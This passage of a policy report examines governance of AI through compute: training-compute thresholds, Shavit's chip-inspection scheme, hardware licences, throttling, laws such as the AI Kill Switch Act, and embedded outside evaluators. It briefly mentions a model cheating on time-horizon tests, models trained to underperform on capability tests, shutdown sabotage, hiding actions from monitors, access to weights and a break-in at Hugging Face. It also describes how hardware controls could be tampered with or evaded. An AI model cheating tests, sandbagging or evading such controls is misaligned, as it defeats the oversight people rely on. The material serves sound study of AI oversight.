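In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Large-scale training uses enough power for outsiders to detect it, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations.

The usual estimate is

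training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A parameter is one of the model's weights. For each token, the hardware does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer can make this estimate before a run starts and check it against the tokens processed so far.

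RL compute is harder to count. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the formula leaves this out. If training uses every generated token once, the total is a third higher than the formula gives. If the developer discards three-quarters of the attempts, generating them all takes more compute than training on the rest. A rule based on compute therefore has to state whether generation counts.

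According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers whose models took more than 10^26. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26, with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

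The time a run takes to reach these figures depends on the number of chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If training uses 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, a cluster of 100,000 chips would do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
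|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

An outsider can check some of this from a data center's power use. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. That is nearly 700 times the daily consumption Ansari gives for training BLOOM, an earlier language model. A power meter would show this consumption, and an infrared image of the building might too.

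But power use shows only how much a site could have computed. Climate simulations, like AI training, draw a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms. Classifiers that also read network and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. In practice, the EU rules and the former US rules relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

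### Shavit's inspection scheme

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check those figures. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) takes its title from Chinchilla, a language model, and sets out a scheme that would work roughly as follows:

1. An authority tracks sales of high-end chips, so that it knows who owns them and where they are.
2. Firmware, the low-level software on each chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
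3. The developer keeps a record of each training run that is detailed enough to show how the run produced those weights. It would include the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
4. An inspector picks chips at random and compares their snapshots with the developer's records. A snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden one.
5. The inspector repeats short stretches of the declared training to check that the record is genuine, then checks whether the run obeyed the rules.

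Exact reproduction is impossible, so in the fifth step the inspector can check only that the repeated stretch ends close to the recorded checkpoint. The parties would have to agree beforehand how close it must be.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections low. If a share s of the chips took part in a hidden run, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

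With s = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. If only half the chips in the hidden run had saved a usable snapshot, the effective share would fall to 0.5%, and the inspector would need about 600 inspections for the same chance of detection.

Using fewer chips would not help a developer escape notice, because the run would last longer and face more inspections. Suppose there are a million chips. A hidden run on 10,000 of them would take 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and inspecting about 32 chips a month would have a roughly 95% chance of catching it before it finished. A run on 2,000 chips would be about a fifth as likely to be caught in any one month but would last five times as long, so the overall chance of catching it would be about the same.

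The scheme depends on the first step, because an inspector can't select a chip that is missing from the list. It also stops a run only if somebody acts on a failed inspection, although the risk of discovery may deter a developer from starting the run.

### Chips that refuse to run

In later designs, the hardware itself would block the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. It would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all the data and instructions that pass in and out. It could enforce rules, and it could sign statements about the work, such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP", without revealing the exact total or the model.

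One possible rule, which comes close to a fully automatic capability gate, would have the processors require regular capability tests during training and stop training if the model exceeded a threshold. The developer could override the result only if the rules allowed it. But the hardware would depend on the same tests as other capability gates. If it had enforced a 40-hour limit on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, someone would still have had to decide how to score the runs in which the model cheated. Petrie and colleagues accept that making such tests reliable when a developer trains its model to underperform is a very difficult open problem.

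#### Licences that run out

A simpler rule is to require a licence, which the chip checks before it runs. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes an offline version, in which an authority signs a permission with a compute budget and an expiry date. The chip verifies the signature, counts its operations against the budget, and stops when the budget is used up or the licence expires. It needs no network connection while the licence is valid. The authority can take its time deciding whether to grant a licence, while the chip enforces that decision continuously.

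The size of the licence determines how quickly this can stop a run. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a budget of 3.5 × 10^19 operations lasts one chip about a day. An authority that refused to renew would wait up to a day for the cluster to stop, compared with 35 seconds for Control Room. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could block any chip that hadn't installed a firmware update in, say, three months. That would be too slow to interrupt a 29-day run, but under their proposal the authority could shorten the interval.

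Shorter licences need more frequent renewals, and a fault in the system would stop legitimate work, as with Control Room. An expiry date also needs a clock that the owner can't change, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among its requirements for the guarantee processor. A compute budget is a useful second limit because the chip can count operations without knowing the date.

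#### Slowing a chip down

A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted its access to memory while it ran AI workloads. Making one level of memory respond eight times more slowly cut text generation speed by 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second.

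A slowdown could be a good response to an alert that may be false. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents produced 99 million tokens between the first flag and the end of the staff's deliberations. At a fifth of the speed, they would produce about 20 million, and a false alarm would only delay the job. However, the simulation covered inference but not training, and somebody would still have to build the circuits into a chip. Ma and Forzani's mechanism also needs a separate monitor to detect problems and trigger it.

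### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Many developers rent their chips from companies that already record much of the information needed to enforce a compute gate. Ansari lists the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn, all of which providers collect for billing and fraud detection. A provider can warn a customer who is approaching a limit without having to look at the customer's data or code. At the rate used above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 3.5 million.

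This is the easiest check to introduce, and the provider can enforce it by cutting off the service. The revoked US order gave providers a similar role by requiring them to report very large clusters and verify the identity of foreign customers.

A provider can count only its own customers' work, so it misses anything a developer runs on its own chips or on chips rented elsewhere. A developer close to the limit may also be the provider's largest customer, which gives the provider a reason not to look closely. Chip-hours are also an imprecise measure, because one customer may get twice as much useful work from an hour as another. Providers would need to share totals with a regulator to catch a run split across several of them, and Ansari rates identity checks as a near-term option largely because that coordination doesn't exist yet.

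### The caps in "Keep the Future Human"

Crossing a threshold in current law triggers extra duties, but a developer that fulfills them may train as large a model as it likes. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for hard limits instead, because he believes nobody could control a superintelligent AI. He suggests starting limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. The second limit is equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips running at peak speed.

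Under his plan, large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive usage data and requests for more computation. The US would first pause larger runs and create a national register, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency could later lower the caps if algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

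Aguirre counts compute more broadly than the usual formula does, including any computation that could have affected a model's output. This closes some loopholes. If a developer used 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and another 2 × 10^26 to train a smaller one on its outputs, the smaller model would count as 1.1 × 10^27 and exceed the cap. But the broader count is much harder to audit, because it stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. A developer that trained on ordinary web pages would have to work out which ones contained unedited text from other models.

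Aguirre proposes that reporting start with good-faith estimates every quarter, with cryptographic proof added later. The initial schedule would be slow, because a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP in one quarter.

The limit on running speed is also very high compared with the computation involved in the incidents described in earlier sections. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so 1,000 agents that together produce 50,000 tokens a second use 10^17 operations a second, a thousandth of the limit. Aguirre designed the limit to prevent runaway superintelligence, and it would not replace monitoring an ordinary cyber evaluation.

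### What exists in 2026

Some designs are far more developed than others. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for enforcing a treaty were the least developed.

| Mechanism | State in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records and power meters | In commercial use | They cover one provider or site at a time |
| Operation counters on H100 chips | In commercial use, for finding faults | Firmware can reach them, so they don't resist tampering |
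| Hardware that proves which code a chip is running | Sold with recent Nvidia chips | Leading AI companies don't offer it to customers who use their models |
| Slowing a chip through its memory | Simulated | No chip includes it |
| Shavit's snapshots and inspections | Proposal | Needs an agreed inspector and a full list of chips |
| Guarantee processors and expiring licences | Proposals that still need research | No working prototype that resists a determined owner |
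| Global compute caps | Proposal | No agreement between governments |

Aguirre is more optimistic and argues that current chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version. Both views can be right, since the difficulty depends on who is trying to defeat the limit. A manufacturer could probably add a basic limit through firmware, much as phone makers can lock a stolen phone remotely, and a company that wanted to comply would have little reason to defeat it. A state with physical possession of the chips would be much harder to stop, and Ansari's ratings are more relevant to that case. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread widely.

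### Where the count misleads

Even an exact count of operations would be an imperfect measure of danger. Epoch AI, cited by Rahman, estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That would put it above the EU threshold but below the Californian one, even though it was one of the most capable models in the world when OpenAI released it.

Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two and a half years later. Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, a tenfold increase in 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models as training runs grow, but misses some that used less compute and are as dangerous as the ones it originally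 covered.

Reusing existing models also makes computation harder to count. A small model distilled from a large one may need little training compute of its own, and fine-tuning adds even less. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another 10 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original total. A rule that restarts the count for each new model will miss almost all the computation used to produce it. Aguirre proposes carrying the full total forward, but then a small company that makes a minor change to an open-weight model may come under rules meant for the model's original developer.

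A model can also achieve more without further training by using more compute at inference. Suppose it solves a problem on 10% of its attempts. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics or hacking. The training compute is the same however many attempts the user makes, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the former US one covers inference.

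Developers can also split training across several smaller sites, which weakens rules that depend on noticing one very large cluster. Rahman concludes from simulations that this is feasible but less efficient. He recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Whistleblowing may be particularly useful because a large project needs many staff, even if its hardware is widely spread.

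### A trigger for closer scrutiny

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms and still use the thresholds to decide which models to examine. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a large compute threshold that determines only whether a planned training run enters a certification process, modelled on the one for aircraft. The developer must get permission before training and submit estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress. A regulator then checks the finished model against requirements for release.

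It is sensible to use a compute threshold to decide which models to evaluate and capability tests to assess them, because compute is easy to estimate before training and the tests measure something much closer to the danger. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, it gets an unnecessary evaluation, which is acceptable as long as only a few companies train models that large.

The weakness is that nobody will test models that never reach the threshold. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this and recommends research into better ways to choose which models to test. The former US order tried one way, setting a lower threshold for biological models. A regulator could also require an evaluation when a model scores well on public benchmarks, however little compute it took to train. That would catch some efficient models, but only after their developers had trained them.

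#### Limits at the point of use

*Beyond Training* surveys 20 mechanisms that regulators could use once a model is running: six for monitoring, seven for verifying what the monitors report, and seven for enforcement. One monitoring mechanism counts the tokens in each request. The enforcement mechanisms include limits on how fast a customer can use a model, controls on what an agent may do, and a switch that suspends a deployment.

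Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms, including all seven for enforcement, have a commercial version of the underlying technology. In hardware, by contrast, enforcement is the least mature part. The difference is mainly in who has to cooperate. A willing provider can already suspend a customer in software, but Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

The ratings show whether the technology exists, but not whether a regulator could rely on it. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five the same rating as Ansari. The other two differed only slightly, so the ratings are probably sound overall. But Ansari based them largely on companies' documentation, and a company's description of its own controls is weak evidence that they work under attack.

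### Objections to control through chips

#### Older chips

Any new hardware rule leaves out the chips people already own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would remain outside the system for a long transition, but predicts that this fraction would fall as new chips spread. If total capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, today's chips would account for about 6% of capacity after four years.

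A training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply they make up, so the percentage is only partly reassuring. A developer with a million old chips could still reach 10^26 FLOP in three days, given the performance assumed above. The transition therefore needs records of who owns the older chips and inspections of the largest collections. Wear and rising power costs would gradually make old chips less attractive, though a developer determined to avoid the controls might use them anyway.

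#### Tampering

The owner of a chip can keep it in a private building for years, which makes it much easier to attack than it would be over a network. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to detect interference and wipe the secret keys that the chip uses to sign its statements. The enclosure could also permanently disable the chip. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip itself, which avoids relying on a single barrier but leaves each block more exposed.

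Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, since no hardware can resist every attack. Nuclear inspectors use seals in a similar way and investigate when they find one broken. This is a realistic standard for a treaty with regular inspections. It is less useful for an automatic gate, because a developer could finish a run before anyone noticed the tampering. This kind of hardware suits Shavit's scheme of random inspections better than a licence that is supposed to stop the run at once.

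#### Secrecy and privacy

A training record contains some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and governments would be even less willing to show their own records to a rival. Shavit's scheme aims to keep models, data and settings confidential. A chip could save a short digital fingerprint instead of the weights, and the detailed checks could be done in a facility that both sides trusted. Guarantee processors would go further by releasing only the conclusion. Inspectors would then have to trust the processor, so Petrie and colleagues want its design to be fully open to examination.

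Users have a separate concern about privacy. A count of chip-hours reveals very little about any individual, but monitoring a model while people use it can expose what they ask. Rules that come closer to regulating inference therefore need stricter limits on what the monitors record and who can read it.

#### Who can switch the chips off

*Resourced Authority* points out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences decides who may compute. Aguirre's default keyholder is the company that sells the chips. Petrie and colleagues consider options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. If the owner sets the rules, the system can help a company prove that it keeps its promises, but it won't restrain a company that changes its mind. If a single government holds the key, it can shut down AI developers, hospitals and banks in other countries if they rely on the same chips.

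Several parties could share control of licensing, with N holders each having a key and each licence needing M signatures. A thief would have to obtain M keys to issue a false licence, and N − M + 1 holders could stop the chips by refusing to sign. With five holders and three required signatures, a thief would need three keys, and three holders could stop the chips. If all five had to sign, false licences would be much harder to issue, but any one holder could halt everybody's work. If only two had to sign, four holders would have to refuse to stop the chips, and two could keep a dangerous run going against the wishes of the other three.

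Limiting the key holders' powers would reduce the damage from a bad decision or a stolen key. A licence requirement could apply only to clusters above a certain size, exempting small users. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that some workloads could be permanently allowed, so that no later rule change could block them. A country that imports its chips would probably insist on similar protections before giving foreign key holders any power over its data centres. Protecting more uses would also reduce what the key holders could stop.

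## Laws and outside inspectors that could compel a gate

Limits built into chips would still need someone with the authority to impose them. Developers currently set most of the limits on their own models and have kept the right to change them.

### Why a company's own gate may not bind it

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development in some cases, which applies only while it believes it has a significant lead.

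Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence over safety research and policy. Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to meet some of the old policy's requirements, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable states.

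The first argument has some merit, since one company's pause does little good if its rivals continue. But it applies at every level of danger, so any company that accepts it has a reason never to stop first.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the other model would already have raised the risk of severe harm, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. OpenAI promises that before making a change, it will confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

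The main argument for putting gates into law is that a rule that applied to every developer at once would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping.

### What the current laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a gate. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025. Signatories also commit to act before proceeding with an unacceptable risk, but each developer defines what is unacceptable and decides whether the risk has reached that level.

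The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that the European Commission could order a company to halt a training run. Its powers over finished models are much stronger. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

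California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to produce documents. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The duty to follow the framework gives a voluntary gate some legal force, but only as the company wrote it. If the framework says only that the company "may" pause, the law does not require it to. The company can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and nothing in the law prevented the change.

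New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is similar, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further on independent audits. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own framework, but usually only after the run has finished.

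The table compares these rules with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| Rule | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework; tests during development; outside evaluation before release, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
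| California's SB 53 | Published framework; a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | 15 days | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

None of these four texts requires software that halts a training run when a test score reaches a limit. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down fully, but the governor vetoed it.

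Authorities can also act after something has gone wrong. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. The attorney general described them as showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit may persuade a company to build better gates, but it can't stop a run that is under way.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

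Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July, the same week OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers to build and maintain the means to stop a model from taking new requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means, but the government would not have a switch of its own.

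According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. They also include unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

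The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so the secretary might restrict one ability before shutting down a model. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the bill covers, would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

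These triggers depend on what a model does rather than what it can do. A model that scored 100% on a hacking test but behaved well would give the secretary no grounds to act. The bill provides a way to stop a model and gives the secretary the authority to order it, but it sets no capability threshold.

It also covers less than its name suggests. It applies only to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, and only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys roughly 7 × 10^25 operations, close to California's threshold, and it will buy more as computing gets cheaper.

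A research model that a company uses only internally would probably fall outside those terms. Anadolu also notes that the emergency powers mostly cover behaviour outside controlled testing, so the July break-in, which began in an evaluation, might not have triggered them.

Government orders may also be too slow. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but much of the attack on Hugging Face took 13 hours or less. An order might prevent a second attack, but the company would have to stop the first one on its own. Requiring developers to maintain a working shutdown system may therefore be more useful than giving the government power to order its use.

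Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) argues against the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use its powers quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and worries that companies would do only the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. The first objection is strong, for the reasons above. The second is weaker here, because requiring companies to be able to shut a model down doesn't prevent them from having better safeguards.

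Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) said in August that the bill needed to pass by the end of the year. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed it as in committee late that month, and it does not appear to have moved since. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on a federal framework for AI. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

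### Certified Safe: a licence to train

A regulator could also step in before anything goes wrong. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, has the most detailed design for this. A new agency, which it calls the Federal AI Administration, would have to approve each stage of a large model's development:

1. The developer reports how much compute it plans to use. A plan for more than 10^26 operations enters the process.
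2. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data, sets out a timeline, and forecasts how well the model will score at various checkpoints, with a range of error for each. It also describes its safety measures and the security of its data centres.
3. A board of independent experts and agency officials checks the application, and the agency grants a Training Authorization if the forecasts are credible and the protections are in place.
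4. During training, the developer tests each checkpoint and compares the results with its forecasts. The agency inspects the site and the run.
5. If a score falls outside its range, the developer has to revise its later forecasts. Significantly higher ones mean stronger security and safety measures, and the board can force a pause.
6. After training, the developer runs an agreed set of experiments to show that the model is fit for release. The agency then sets the conditions for its use.

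The board could order a pause in two situations. One is an extreme surprise, such as a model that is already among the best in the world a third of the way through training and still improving fast. The other is a revised forecast so high that the board would probably have refused permission if it had seen that forecast at the start.

Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will score 20% on a hacking test halfway through training and 40% at the end, give or take 5 points. The board approves safeguards that are adequate for scores up to 55%. Halfway through, the model scores 31%.

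The developer now has to revise its forecast, and it could reasonably do so in at least two ways. If the model stays 11 points ahead of schedule, it will finish at 51%, and the existing safeguards are enough. If it is learning faster than expected and gains another 31 points in the second half, it will finish at 62%, and the run should pause. The developer has an obvious reason to prefer the first forecast, so the board needs people who can tell which is more likely.

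The main strength of this design is that an unexpected result is enough to trigger a response. In August, OpenAI found within a few days that Astra might be at the Critical level. Under *Certified Safe*, a large enough jump between checkpoints would have required a response even if the model had still been below every threshold. Developers would also have a reason to forecast accurately, because forecasting too high would mean paying for unnecessary safeguards and forecasting too low would risk a pause.

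A developer could try to protect itself by asking for wide forecast ranges. With a range of 15 points either way, a score of 31% would have been within the forecast and had no consequences. *Certified Safe* allows wide ranges for unusual models but expects developers to narrow them during training. Narrowing them may be difficult, as Anthropic's experience with its safety buffer showed.

Even here, the gate is not automatic, because the board decides whether to pause. The board also depends on tests that the developer runs and could falsify. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this risk and would give the agency broad powers to inspect sites and demand information. An honest developer's tests could still produce a result as unclear as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the board would have to decide what to do with it.

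Aviation regulators have an easier job at the final stage. One of their rules requires a twin-engine plane to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway, which an engineer can measure. No similarly clear rule exists for whether an AI model is safe to release. Aviation regulators also add conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Such conditions are much harder to write in advance for new AI models, which are often unusual in ways that nobody knows about until after training.

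### Inspectors inside the companies

In September 2026, AI companies started to promise some outside inspection that no law required. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. At the end of the month, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump had praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

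Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to be on site. Outsiders used to test mostly the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Tests at that point could not have caught the July break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Outsiders also need to see whether a company's monitors cover all its internal work and how staff respond to alerts, neither of which they can learn by testing a model.

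#### What has begun

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

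Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties fit poorly with the principle in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent of the company they examine.

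OpenAI announced four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; no veto on publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring on the largest RL run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed for such assessments |
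| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff take part in interviews |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks; access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish findings |

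Depending on the work, OpenAI gives the assessors access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR's assignment is particularly relevant to a gate because it covers a live training run and the system meant to catch problems in it.

But these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and decide which employees they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, is more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He considers the four assessors good choices and welcomes work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but he agrees that they don't have employee-level access. Both criticisms seem fair. Letting a company decide which employees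 the assessors meet seriously weakens an inspection, because the employee who knows about a skipped test may not be on the list.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

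#### What inspectors can and cannot do

Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom banking regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to change how it operates. METR can see a great deal and publish its findings, but it has no reported power to stop a training run at either company, and the company still decides how to respond to a bad finding.

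Publication can put pressure on a company, but it is slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it means the public may hear about a dangerous run only after it has ended.

An inspector could do more if the company had to make claims that can be proved wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. For example, if OpenAI claimed that Control Room could stop every research job that uses its models, an evaluator could disprove the claim by finding one job that kept running. A law could then make approval of a run depend on the outcome, so that outside evaluators would have a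 role in the gate without making the final decision.

### The objections to outside control

#### Expertise and cost

A regulator would need staff who understand the newest models, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. Even experts struggle with the amount of material. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, two from METR and one from another non-profit, had six days on site. If each read a page a minute for eight hours a day, together they would get through fewer than 9,000 pages. The 1,000 agents in the earlier timeline would write that much in about two minutes. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found had significantly worse judgment than people.

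More money would help build expertise. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. A regulator could also rely on outside experts, as the board in *Certified Safe* would. Lack of expertise is a reason to start building an inspectorate early, but also to be cautious about giving a new one the power to stop work.

Approval would take time and money, which would be hardest on small companies. A compute threshold exempts most of them, at least until training on that scale becomes cheap. For the largest developers, delay is the more serious problem. *Certified Safe* proposes limiting it by having the agency and the developer plan the final experiments while the model is still training. Forced pauses would still be expensive, but OpenAI has already accepted pauses of up to two weeks without a regulator requiring them.

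#### Secrecy

AI companies worry that inspectors will take trade secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. The ban on working at two companies seems sensible, but having employees watch would make honest conversations between evaluators and staff much less likely.

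Agreeing on what to publish is harder, because the details a company considers most secret are often the ones that show how risky a model is. Reuters' sources said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. A government inspector could avoid some of this dispute by seeing everything and publishing only a verdict, as tax and banking authorities often do, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

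#### Concentrated power

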